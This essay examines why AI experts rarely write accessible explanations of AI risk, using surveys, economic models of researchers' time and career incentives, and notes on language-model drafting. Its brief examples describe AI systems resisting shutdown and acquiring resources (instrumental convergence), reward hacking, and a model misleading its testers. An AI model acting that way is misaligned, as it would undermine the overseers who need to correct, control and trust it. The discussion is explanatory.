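# Why experts rarely write about AI risk for the general public, and what could change it

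## Who the experts are, what they write, and what readers lack

AI risk means the possible serious harms of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these harms come from misuse, such as criminals automating fraud, a government automating surveillance, or someone getting help to make a weapon. Others come from malfunction, as when a hospital relies on software that gives wrong answers in a confident tone. Some researchers also fear that very capable systems could pursue goals nobody meant to give them, and that people would be unable to correct them or switch them off. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and "alignment" for the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.

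Experts, meaning people who research AI or its risks for a living, write a great deal, mostly for each other. Only a small part of their output seems to be accessible explanations, meaning texts, talks or videos that an educated person with no background in AI can follow from start to finish. It is hard to establish how small that part is.

### Where experts work and what they publish

No register of AI experts exists. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, wanted to survey them, it settled for 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Its researcher Giancarlo Pasquini told *Communications of the ACM*, for *What Do You Think About AI?*, that there was "no definitive source of who is an AI expert". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 authors on AI papers posted to one website, arXiv,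 in a little over four years. Most of them work on making AI do things, and only some work on what could go wrong.

University researchers are the largest group, at least among those who answer surveys. They write papers for journals and major machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and often post preprints, versions that have not yet been peer reviewed. Researchers at AI companies also write papers and preprints, within whatever limits their employers set. They also write the long technical reports that companies release with new models, which include results from tests of what a model can do and how it misbehaves. Non-profits and government institutes publish evaluations of particular models and briefings for officials.

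Independent researchers, many of whom live on grants, tend to post on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their posts are seldom written for the general public, though they can look that way because they are free to read and often chatty. A typical post replies to an earlier one, which was itself a reply, so a newcomer would have to read back through a series of posts to find where the discussion began.

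Writing for general readers appears elsewhere, in newspapers, magazines, explainer sites, and books from trade publishers. It also has to be a different kind of writing.

### One idea in two forms

Instrumental convergence is a basic concept in the study of existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, regardless of their main objectives. Mathematical papers state versions of it as theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. They show that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more future options open. A specialist can check such a claim and dispute whether the conditions hold for real systems, but an outsider can do very little with it.

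A writer might explain the idea to an outsider like this. A firm uses an AI system to run its warehouse. If someone switches the system off, the shelves stay empty, so staying on helps it do its job. Staying on would also help a system that designs drugs or trades shares. So systems with very different purposes might all act to stop people from switching them off, even though nobody programmed them to want to survive. They might also try to get more money and computing power, since both help with almost any job.

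The second version is several times as long as Field's line, but it leaves out the conditions. The writer must decide whether to restore them, knowing that colleagues will notice the omission but that general readers may stop reading if the conditions are included.

Words that experts and the public share also cause confusion. In the blog post *Public engagement with AI*, science communication scholar Nerlich (2025) observes that lay people take "AI alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in general. Researchers who use the phrase often mean something much narrower, such as preventing reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing the task its designers intended. Both uses are legitimate, and a reader can finish an article without realizing that the term has two meanings.

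### What AI researchers worry about

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) makes it hard to believe that experts as a group are worried about AI and only need to explain their warning.

In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors from its arXiv list. Of these, 7,595 started the survey (the 7.6% response rate the team reports) and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 sets of answers, so the results rest on about 4% of the people invited. The survey was only in English, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the team assumes some self-selection. The arXiv list left out people who post on forums but never post there, which matters for the independent researchers.

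The team asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Roughly 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

It is easy to read too much into that figure, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could still sensibly name fraud or unemployment. The coders also had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), which some readers would count as the same fear. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so adding these shares to the original figure gives at most 12%. On the other hand, malicious use, the most common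 worry, is also a form of AI risk in the broad sense.

A survey by the research group AI Impacts asked a different question and gives a very different impression. Field cites its finding that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike that approach because it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. Still, the two results can both be right, because many people think a disaster has a real chance of happening but worry more about something else.

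Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding at UCL, also wrote up the result for general readers, and her piece is a fair example of an accessible explanation. It opens with a line from a recent book and leaves out the statistical tests. But the title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, comes with the answer "Our survey suggests not", which is more than the survey can support. Few researchers put the threat first, and the survey question could not show how many were concerned about it at all.

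Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. It also notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The field moves quickly, so the 3% may well have changed since mid-2024.

In the UCL results, 5.4% of respondents named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their chief worry and 5.1% named hype, each more than the share who named existential risk. One respondent was troubled that people do not see current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Researchers with this view may want to write for the public, but they would tell readers to be less alarmed.

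The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, describes how researchers view public engagement, meaning all contact between researchers and the public. They tend to hold a "deficit model", which attributes the public's mistrust of AI to a lack of knowledge. They want the public involved in how society uses a technology, but not in deciding what to develop. They also think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Social scientists have criticised the deficit model for decades, and Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM that people hold nuanced views of AI without knowing the technical detail. An expert who shares the deficit model may still write a good introduction, but risks answering questions readers did not have.

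### Experts who have not met the arguments

Field's own survey is much smaller, but it measures how well AI researchers know the ideas behind the warnings, which the UCL team did not measure. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with a list of terms on a five-point scale. For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, which does not match the detailed results.) More respondents were familiar with the alignment problem, with 47% choosing one of the two highest levels.

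Respondents who knew the terms worried more. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature, but worry could also lead people to read more. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they would produce some of the correlation by themselves. Field also gave everyone a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or about technology more widely. Opinions barely changed, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of Field's explanation.

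In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have held both opinions, so neither "experts warn" nor "experts dismiss" describes the sample accurately.

An expert may not write about AI risk for the public simply because they have nothing alarming to say or have never looked into it. Concerns about time, reputation and employers matter only for experts who have something to say. Those experts include sceptics, because a clear account of why the fear of extinction is misplaced would also be an accessible explanation of AI risk.

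### What the public asks for

The evidence of demand is mostly about science in general. In *Public Attitudes to Science*, Ipsos' 2025 survey of 5,281 British adults, 62% felt they saw or heard too little about science, up from 47% in 2019. Part of that rise could come from the survey's move from face-to-face to mainly online interviews. The share who felt informed about science fell from 51% to 43% over the same period. Ipsos cautions that the 62% reflects a general interest and doesn't necessarily mean that people want to hear more from scientists about ethics.

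Other British polls also show public interest. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE, 2026) surveyed 8,000 adults and found that around half had not engaged with research recently but would like to. A 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the science ministry, found that 73% wanted scientists to take an active role in informing policy debates.

In the United States, Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists*, report on 7,066 adults whom they surveyed in September and October 2025. Asked what science events should offer, 89.1% wanted the chance to learn how science works. Only 35.4% wanted to try to change scientists' minds about how they do their research. People mainly want to learn, it seems, and 71.5% agreed that scientists want to teach people about the scientific process. Fewer believed that scientists like the company: 53.1%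 said that public engagement is part of a scientist's job, but just 30.8% thought scientists enjoy interacting with the public. They may be too gloomy about that. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported in 2026 a clear and growing wish among academic researchers to support public engagement. (Neither finding is specific to AI.)

The polls on AI itself measure worry and self-rated knowledge rather than demand. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.6% of Americans expect AI to be very or extremely risky for society, while 25.5% expect it to be very or extremely beneficial. Only about 40% said they knew what it means to say an AI is "hallucinating", one of the most widely used AI terms. In Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), a poll across 21 countries, 44% of Americans said they knew a little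 about AI tools and 18% said they knew nothing.

In Britain, 55% of women and 40% of men felt uninformed about AI, according to Ipsos' *The application of science*. Yet AI was among the topics on which people felt relatively well informed, and they were still divided over it. Ipsos therefore doubts that more information would by itself settle people's concerns. Explanations may not produce agreement, and people may want to understand AI without wanting to be persuaded.

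### How scarce introductions are

Nobody seems to have measured how much of experts' writing on AI risk the general public can follow. A proper measurement would require collecting what experts publish on the subject in a given year, testing samples on readers from outside the field, and reporting what share those readers could follow. Without that, the evidence that experts rarely write things the public can follow is indirect.

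Some of the evidence points against it. Well-known books on the subject include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Field easily found short readings for the experiment, including an excerpt from Russell and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five academics answer that question for readers of The Conversation, a news site. Most people in the British survey who had looked for scientific information said it was easy to find and understand, though they may have been looking up topics other than AI, such as vaccines or the weather.

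On the other side, Nerlich works on science communication and still had to ask who the AI science communicators are. Most of the machine-learning researchers Field surveyed had not learned a basic idea from a neighbouring specialism. This evidence is only suggestive; Field's respondents, for example, may have had introductions available but no interest in reading them.

The shortage is probably worse for some kinds of writing than for others. Karanam notes that headlines have been full of warnings for years, and a reader can learn in a minute that some scientists fear extinction. A few prominent authors have made the general case for that fear in books. But Bostrom's and Russell's books came out before ChatGPT, and research has moved a long way since. A reader who wants to know what experts found this year, how they tested it and why other experts doubt it will more often end up with a preprint,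 a company report or a forum post.

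## The hours an explanation takes, and who gets the benefit

An expert who already understands such a preprint or forum post is often the best person to turn it into an introduction. Doing so would take many hours, and most of the benefit would go to people the expert will never meet.

### The choice as an inequality

A simple model from economics helps to separate the different things people mean when they say they are too busy to write. An expert writes an accessible explanation if

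G + aB > wh + L

G is the expert's private gain from writing, such as a fee, an invitation to speak or the pleasure of doing it well. B is the public benefit, which is what everyone else gains. The expert gives B a weight, a, which is 0 for someone who cares nothing for other people and 1 for someone who values a stranger's gain as much as their own. The writing takes h hours, and w is the value the expert puts on an hour of other work. The product of h and w is the opportunity cost, or the value of the work the expert gives up. L is the expected loss from risks such as being misquoted or receiving a lot of abuse.

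*Factors affecting public engagement by researchers* (Hamlyn, Shanahan and colleagues, 2015) quotes a British academic who said, "Every hour I spend on public engagement is an hour away from writing". This academic's pay depended on academic output, and the next national assessment of research called for at least four publications. The harm researchers risk by speaking publicly varies more from person to person than the time they lose. In *Science, Society and Responsibility* (2026), the physicist Donald thinks a school visit or a festival talk is harmless enough for most scientists, but that those who stand up to the anti-science lobby can face much worse consequences. In some fields these have included death threats.

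A university researcher is considering writing a 4,000-word introduction to how testers check AI models for dangerous abilities. The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Writing it alone would take the researcher 60 hours, each worth £50 in other work. Expected losses are £500 and the private gain is £800. If 10,000 people read the piece and each learns something worth £2, the public benefit is £20,000. The researcher values each £1 of benefit to readers at 5p, so a is 0.05.

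Writing therefore brings £800 + £1,000 = £1,800 and costs £3,000 + £500 = £3,500, so the researcher does something else. But if we count the readers' gains in full, the introduction would have been worth £20,800, about six times its cost. Even if every hour of research were worth another £100 to the rest of the world, the cost would rise only to £9,500.

Economists call a benefit that goes to people who do not pay for it a positive externality, and they expect people to produce too little of anything that has one. Readers could in principle pay the writer, but most explanations are free to read, and someone who understands AI a bit better after reading one has no easy way to pay for that benefit. The problem is worse when several experts could write the same introduction, because each can reasonably hope that another will.

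With these numbers the researcher would write if a were above 0.135, or if the job took less than 26 hours.

### Experts who care a great deal

A low value of a is a poor description of many people who work on AI risk, since some of them chose the field because they fear for everyone else. The model can still explain why they might not write, but it needs one more step. An hour of research has a value to the expert, g, and a value to everyone else, b, so w = g + ab. Put that into the inequality, collect the terms, and the expert writes if

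(G − gh − L) + a(B − bh) > 0

An expert who cares little about other people (a low a) will decide based on the private balance, G − gh − L. The public balance, B − bh, compares the good an explanation would do with the good the same hours of research would do. It matters more to experts who care more about others. If it is positive, an expert who cares enough will write, but if it is negative, caring more makes writing less attractive.

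Suppose a worried researcher at a non-profit considers writing the same introduction. The researcher counts readers' gains in full, and believes an hour of research is worth £50 to themselves and £350 to the world, because it might help prevent a disaster.

| Invented figures | University researcher | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain (G) | £800 | £800 |
| Public benefit (B) | £20,000 | £20,000 |
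| Weight on public benefit (a) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hours (h) | 60 | 60 |
| Value of an hour of other work (w) | £50 | £400 |
| Expected losses (L) | £500 | £500 |
| Gains, G + aB | £1,800 | £20,800 |
| Costs, wh + L | £3,500 | £24,500 |

Neither researcher writes for the public, and a fee of £2,000 would persuade only the university researcher to start. An appeal to duty might also persuade the university researcher. Donald makes one, arguing that every scientist should take some responsibility for talking about their work in widely accessible ways. The worried researcher already feels that duty but thinks research is the better way to meet it, and would start writing only after revising their estimate of what research or explanation achieves.

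That estimate is shaky, because nobody can measure what an hour of alignment research is worth to the world, and people who have given their careers to it are not neutral judges. People also often make the mistake of valuing the hour at the average for their research, when the hours they give up are seldom average. Someone who writes on a Friday afternoon may lose an hour of email or a meeting that did not need them, and w should then be much lower. But good explanatory writing may need the same morning hours, when people are fresh, that good research does.

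Universities face the question too. LSE's *A work in progress* (2018), a blog post about the survey by Hamlyn and colleagues, discusses how much public engagement would be enough and how greater rewards for it would affect research and teaching. So more explanations would not necessarily be better. The model implies that there are too few where a low *a* keeps experts from writing them, but it doesn't settle whether there are too few where experts are weighing one public benefit against another.

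### Where the hours go

Hardly anyone seems to have recorded how long it takes to write an accessible explanation of AI risk. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has described a two-month delay in writing up a result, but that doesn't tell us how many hours the writing took. The 60 hours in the example are therefore a guess, as is this breakdown: 2 hours to choose a reader, 8 to find out what that reader lacks, 10 for examples, 20 for drafts, 8 for tests on readers and 12 for corrections.

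A hospital manager who buys software and a school-leaver choosing a degree need different introductions to the same tests, so an expert has to choose a reader. Experts who don't choose tend to write for their colleagues.

Then the expert has to find out what the chosen reader doesn't know, and experts are bad at guessing this. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named the problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiment, one group looked at past figures for real companies and predicted the companies' 1980 earnings. Another group also saw the actual 1980 earnings and had to estimate what the first group had predicted. They earned more for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to ignore what they knew, but their estimates still leaned towards the true figures. When informed people traded assets whose payout depended on the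 uninformed group's predictions, the bias fell by about half.

Experts have to set aside years of reading, rather than the one number those participants had just learned, and they usually get no reward for guessing right. Elizabeth Newton studied a task closer to explaining in her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. People tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise about half, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, much as a researcher who writes "the model was fine-tuned" knows the whole procedure behind the phrase.

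Experts can't easily see this gap, so they have to ask people like the intended reader. Eight hours would be enough for a few of these conversations, and some of what comes up will be surprising. An expert who worries about explaining reward hacking may find that the reader doesn't understand what it means to train a model.

A good example has to be familiar to the reader and work like the real thing in the respects that matter. A warehouse system that resists being switched off is a reasonable example of instrumental convergence, but some readers will picture a machine that is afraid to die, so the writer has to prevent that misreading or find another example. Experts in mature fields can borrow examples that generations of teachers have tried out. Writers on AI risk have fewer to borrow, and a popular one may illustrate a claim researchers have since dropped.

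Drafting probably takes longest for experts who have never written for the public, since research papers follow a fixed plan and a popular article needs one of its own. Some of that time is needed only for the first article. Academics told Hamlyn and colleagues that when they are short of time, they fall back on activities they already know will work. That's sensible for each of them, but it means that an expert who gives talks will keep giving them, and that a first article always looks like more work than another talk.

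Testing a draft on a reader is easy to skip. Friends will usually say yes when asked whether a draft is clear, so it is more useful to ask one to explain the main point back and to watch where they slow down. Each friend can do this only once, because after reading one draft they are no longer new to the subject.

Colleagues will point out conditions that an explanation leaves out, and the writer has to decide which omissions mislead readers. In AI, a new model or result can also make part of an introduction wrong within months. The writer must then keep updating it or leave an out-of-date text online under their own name.

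### Research debt and the journal *Distill*

AI researchers have thought about this problem before, mostly on behalf of other researchers. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google, argued that fields pile up a kind of debt when people publish findings without doing the work of making them understandable. Ideas stay half-digested, notation stays clumsy, and newcomers must struggle through all of it. Olah and Carter called the remedy distillation, which means rewriting existing research so that it is easier to understand. (It has nothing to do with the machine-learning technique of the same name.)

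Their central argument is that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so a little more effort by the author can save a great deal of effort overall. In the invented example, 60 hours of writing would save more time than it took if each of the 10,000 readers saved 22 seconds. This calculation treats an expert's hour and a reader's hour as equal, which the worried researcher would dispute, but it shows how large B can become when the audience is big.

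Olah and Carter also warned that good distillation often changes the idea itself rather than just polishing it. They thought this could take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. People who wanted to do it lacked a career path because colleagues did not regard it as a real research contribution.

*Distill*, an online journal that both of them helped to found, tried to solve that part of the problem by giving clear, often interactive articles about machine learning the status of peer-reviewed papers. In July 2021 its editors announced a one-year pause that they said might last indefinitely. The volunteer editors were burning out, and they doubted that authors needed a journal when they could publish such articles themselves. They had also come to think that the main bottleneck was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills the articles required, rather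 than the lack of a respectable place to publish.

*Distill* raised G in the inequality but did little to lower h, and its high standards probably raised it. A plain article without interactive graphics would take fewer hours. The journal's readers could mostly follow some mathematics, so an accessible explanation of the same research would have needed to cover more background.

### What researchers say about time

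Three British surveys asked researchers about public engagement, and lack of time was a major obstacle in all of them. The surveys covered lectures, festivals, school visits and many other activities as well as writing. They also included researchers from many fields, so they can't show whether AI experts are different.

For a 2006 report, the Royal Society surveyed nearly 1,500 scientists and engineers, and 64% said the need to spend more time on their research stopped them from doing more to communicate with the public.

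In 2015 Hamlyn and colleagues surveyed 2,454 researchers, including some in the arts, humanities and social sciences, for a group of British research funders. The response rate was 22%, and the team warned that people who value public engagement may have been more likely to reply. When asked for the three main things that stopped them from doing more public engagement, 61% chose competing pressures on their time. Lack of opportunities and lack of funding came next, at 26% each.

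The details suggest that most of these researchers meant it when they said they had no time, rather than using it as a polite way to say no. Among those who wanted to do more public engagement, 71% named time as an obstacle, compared with 49% of those who were content or wanted to do less. People with teaching duties named it more often than people who only did research (69% against 50%). Ogbukagu, Eberl and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of public engagement in research and barriers to participation*, found the same complaint among enthusiasts. Their 99 participants, recruited mainly through the website of an engagement project, described workload as one of the barriers, even though 68.5% rated their own participation as high or very high.

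The Academy of Medical Sciences reports that the share of researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics who wanted to engage more with the public had risen from 45% to 53% since 2006, and the share who saw engagement as a core part of their role had risen from 28% to 37%.

Only 18% of researchers in 2015 put lack of recognition among their top three obstacles to public engagement, and 14% said engagement did not help their careers. But Hamlyn and colleagues also surveyed 269 staff whose jobs included helping researchers with public engagement, and 53% of them named lack of recognition. Of these staff, 44% said their institution offered nothing beyond informal praise, and only a quarter said engagement counted in performance reviews or promotion.

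The two groups may be describing the same thing. In interviews, researchers made it clear that lack of time was really a matter of priorities, and that research and publications came first partly because careers depended on them. An hour of research is worth more to someone whose next promotion depends on it, so surveys record weak recognition for engagement as lack of time. One scientist advised a young colleague to do public engagement if they liked, but added, "don't feel it will benefit you in the short term". In a literature review for the same project, also called *Factors affecting public engagement by researchers*, Burchell (2015) thought engagement would inevitably struggle for time in a profession driven by research.

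In 2015, about a quarter of researchers agreed that people who do a lot of public engagement are not well regarded by other researchers, though more disagreed. Among those who were very active in engagement, 34% agreed, which may reflect experience or greater alertness to slights. The Royal Society had found about a fifth agreeing with a similar statement in 2006, which is too close to suggest a trend. Of the scientists and engineers who had a clear view in 2015, 79% thought their department was supportive, up from 71%, but colleagues can support engagement in general and still think less of someone who does it every week.

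The Royal Society commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to update the questions for the latest survey, in 2025. Researchers still reported considerable barriers. Their employers often did not treat engagement as a core activity or an important part of career progression, so it was hard to prioritise when time and money were short. The Royal Society also notes that financial pressure has led to cuts in the support jobs that used to save researchers some of this work. It wants universities to count engagement in workloads and promotions. The 2025 survey is a poor basis for measuring change since 2015, because it reached people partly through an open link. The University of Manchester's *Share your views and experience* (2025), for example, invited readers to complete the survey and pass it on, especially to researchers who did no engagement.

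### Expecting powerful AI soon

Some AI safety researchers think that this year's research matters far more than research in ten years' time, because they expect AI that can do most human work within a few years and believe that what people do before then could decide how it turns out. University scientists in general have no special reason to think this about their own research.

An hour of research matters more to a researcher who believes the problem has to be solved within two years. At 1,800 working hours a year, a 60-hour article takes up 1.7% of the next two years, compared with 0.17% of the next twenty, and the researcher can't make up the lost hours after the two years are over.

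Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, on what someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." Hilton was talking about research papers. The same article cites a 2023 post in which David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. People who feel this way about writing for specialists in a neighboring field are unlikely to feel more urgency about writing for the general public.

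But expecting powerful AI changes more than w. A lot of research takes years to produce anything useful, and someone who expects the decisive moment in two years should value slow research less. Public understanding can also be slow to matter, but it sometimes helps quickly, for instance if a parliament is already debating a law. Popular articles also avoid some of the delays that put researchers off papers, since a magazine or a personal website can publish in days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

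Researchers also risk postponing explanations indefinitely. One who waits because the next two years look decisive may have the same reason to wait a year later, and meanwhile more research goes unexplained.

Another reply to researchers who say they are too busy is that explaining their work improves it, so the hours are not lost. Writing for a stranger forces them to say what a term means and why a step follows, and sometimes they find that it doesn't. In the 2015 survey, 1,276 people agreed that public engagement improves the quality of their research and 528 disagreed. Of those who agreed, 7% avoided engagement, compared with 18% of those who disagreed, though people who enjoy an activity tend to speak well of it. The survey did not measure whether the research got better.

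In the invented example, a small benefit would be enough. The worried researcher falls £3,700 short of writing, which is a little over nine hours of research at £400 an hour, so 60 hours of explaining would be worthwhile if it saved ten hours of confusion later. AI safety may have more to gain than most fields, since Transformer describes a small community whose ideas do not get enough outside scrutiny, though a talk to researchers from another field might supply that scrutiny in less time. The early hours, when the writer is working out what the claim is, are likely to help much more than the later ones spent on wording and corrections.

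### What language models change

A language model can now produce a readable draft in a minute, which changes all of these costs. In the invented example, suppose a model cuts drafting from 20 hours to 5, so that the whole job takes 45. The university researcher's costs fall to £2,750, still well above the £1,800 of gains. The worried researcher's costs fall to £18,500, below the £20,800 of gains, so this person would now write. Saving hours makes the most difference to people who value their time most highly.

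That assumes the draft needs no extra checking. If checking took 10 more hours, the total would be 55, and the worried researcher would go back to research. Two studies from 2025 suggest that drafts from the models of the time did need extra checking. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models tended to make findings sound broader than they were, even when asked to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as summaries written by people.

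Overstating a finding while simplifying it is an especially awkward mistake when the subject is AI risk. "The model misled its testers in 12% of runs of this scenario" can easily become "AI models deceive people", which is shorter and easier to read but a much stronger claim. A newcomer would not notice the change, and an expert would notice it only by checking the draft against the source.

The press team at *Science* spent about a year testing ChatGPT's ability to summarize research papers. The team reported in 2025 that the model could imitate the structure of their briefs but often sacrificed accuracy for simplicity. They worried that checking its summaries could take as much effort as writing their own.

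Models have improved a great deal since those tests, so a draft today should contain fewer such errors. But the time it takes to check a draft is falling more slowly than the time it takes to write one. An expert who signs an article is responsible for all of it, and has to read every sentence to find the mistakes even if there are two instead of ten. It is also hard for experts to leave judgements about the field to a model. They often disagree about which of this year's results will hold up and which omissions would mislead a reader, and a model can hide that disagreement by smoothly presenting one side.

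Models can help with the earlier steps too. They can list terms a newcomer might not know, suggest twenty examples so that the expert can pick the best one, or read a draft in the role of a school-leaver. But a model trained on most of the internet is also subject to the curse of knowledge and may fail to flag a sentence that would confuse a real school-leaver, so it is still worth asking a few people to read the draft.

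The same tools may also offset part of the saving. If they let a researcher run more experiments in a day, an hour of research becomes more valuable, so w rises as h falls. With drafting cut to 5 hours and no extra checking, the worried researcher would again decide not to write the article if the value of their hour rose by 13%, from £400 to £452.

B also changes. A reader with a difficult preprint can now ask a chatbot to explain it, and keep asking until it makes sense. Another general introduction to AI risk is therefore probably worth less than it was in 2020. An expert can still add things a chatbot can't because nobody has published them, such as which results colleagues privately doubt or what happened in failed experiments.

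## What popular writing does to a research career

Many British researchers who said they had no time for public engagement meant that research did more for their careers. Whether this is true for an AI researcher depends on who decides on their next job, promotion or grant, and what those people consider.

### Who gives credit, and for what

A new professor at a North American university usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. A committee then judges the candidate's research, teaching and service, which can include anything from committee work to public talks. According to *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, most departments in the 1980s wanted excellence in at least one of the three, but by the 2000s they expected it in all three and gave research the most weight. Most faculty assumed that good teaching and service could not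 make up for a weak publication record.

Universities usually count popular articles as service, not research. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) searched 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. At least 90% of each type of university mentioned traditional outputs such as journal articles, books and grants. Half of all the universities, and three quarters of the research universities, mentioned citation counts or similar metrics. The word "public" appeared in documents from 75% of the universities, with "service" near it 1,170 times and "research" near it 668 times.

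Universities differ in how much credit their rules give for popular writing. The psychology department at the University of Guelph normally assesses trade books and magazine articles as service to the community. The physical sciences division at the University of Wisconsin–Madison lets professional service, including public engagement, strengthen a candidate's case but not form the basis of it. The University of Windsor accepts publicly engaged work as research. A word search of the rules can't show how committees vote, and a committee may be more lenient or stricter than its rules.

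Candidates for tenure often don't know how popular writing will affect their case. *Public engagement*, a report on focus groups with American faculty, quotes an untenured professor who knew what a publication did for the file but said, "I don't know what public engagement does to my tenure file." That uncertainty is enough reason for a cautious researcher to write another paper instead of something for the public.

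Most university AI researchers are computer scientists, who care more about papers at the big machine learning conferences than about journal articles. Reviewers there judge whether a paper is sound, original and important, and they accept about a quarter of submissions. An introduction to known results would fail on originality. ICLR, one of these conferences, has run a separate track for blog posts about published research, but those posts are for other researchers.

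Reputations also form before conferences. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter (now X) before a conference starts. AI researchers therefore have good reason to write short, catchy summaries of their work, though the readers who can help their careers are mostly colleagues.

AI companies rarely publish how they assess research staff, but a researcher's standing probably depends on improving the company's models or producing results that colleagues can use. A popular article does neither, although it may attract recruits.

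Non-profits and independent researchers depend on a small number of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). According to Transformer, which it also funds, it had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Donors like this could reward accessible explanations without having to persuade a tenure committee. But they also need to judge whether applicants can do research, and many applicants have forum posts rather than papers to show. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher needs more than a job in the field and has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. So these researchers, too, are judged by specialists, who don't need introductory explanations.

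### Why rewarding papers reduces explanations

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, published in 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A simple version of the model shows how a university can discourage accessible explanations even if no one there disapproves of them.

A researcher spends p hours a day on papers and x hours on explanations. The employer rewards each hour on papers with b, in the form of money, prestige or a better chance of promotion. An hour on explanations brings only the satisfaction of doing it, s. Work becomes more tiring as the hours add up, and time spent on one task also makes the other more tiring. A formula for the total cost to the researcher that has these features is

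p²/2 + x²/2 + kpx

The number k shows how much the tasks compete. At 0 they don't compete at all, and close to 1 they draw on the same energy. The researcher adds hours to each task until the last hour costs as much as it brings:

b = p + kx
s = x + kp

Solving the two equations gives

p = (b − ks)/(1 − k²)
x = (s − kb)/(1 − k²)

In the second line b has a minus sign, so a bigger reward for papers means fewer hours on explanations. The researcher enjoys explaining as much as before, and nobody has punished it. With k at 0.5 and s at 4, the day looks like this:

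| Reward for papers (b) | Hours on papers | Hours on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min |
| 6 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 8 | 8 h | 0 |

Employers could remedy this by rewarding explanations as well as papers, but they would have to measure how good the explanations are. Reviewers judge a paper before it is published, and its citations can be counted later. A good explanation helps readers understand something new, but nobody tests whether they do. Page views are easy to count, but an alarming headline raises them too. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, tying rewards to a poor measure makes a worker's income depend on luck. Workers who dislike risk want compensation for that, so the employer attaches smaller rewards to poorer measures.

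The model also implies that an employer who wants two kinds of work but can measure only one should reward that kind less than it would if it wanted only that kind. Suppose a university values an hour on papers at P and an hour on explanations at E, can reward only papers, and measures those perfectly. Its best reward for papers is then b = P − kE. If P and E are both 6 and k is 0.5, b should be 3, half of what it should be if the university did not care about explanations.

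Universities have done the opposite. Perhaps they do not value explanations much, because the benefit goes to people outside the university. A university that does value them may still be unable to change things by itself, since a researcher with many papers will get offers from other universities whatever the current one does. (The model has only one employer.)

All this assumes that k is positive. If writing for the public made researchers better at writing papers, k would be negative, and rewarding papers would also lead to more popular writing.

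### What researchers think their employers reward

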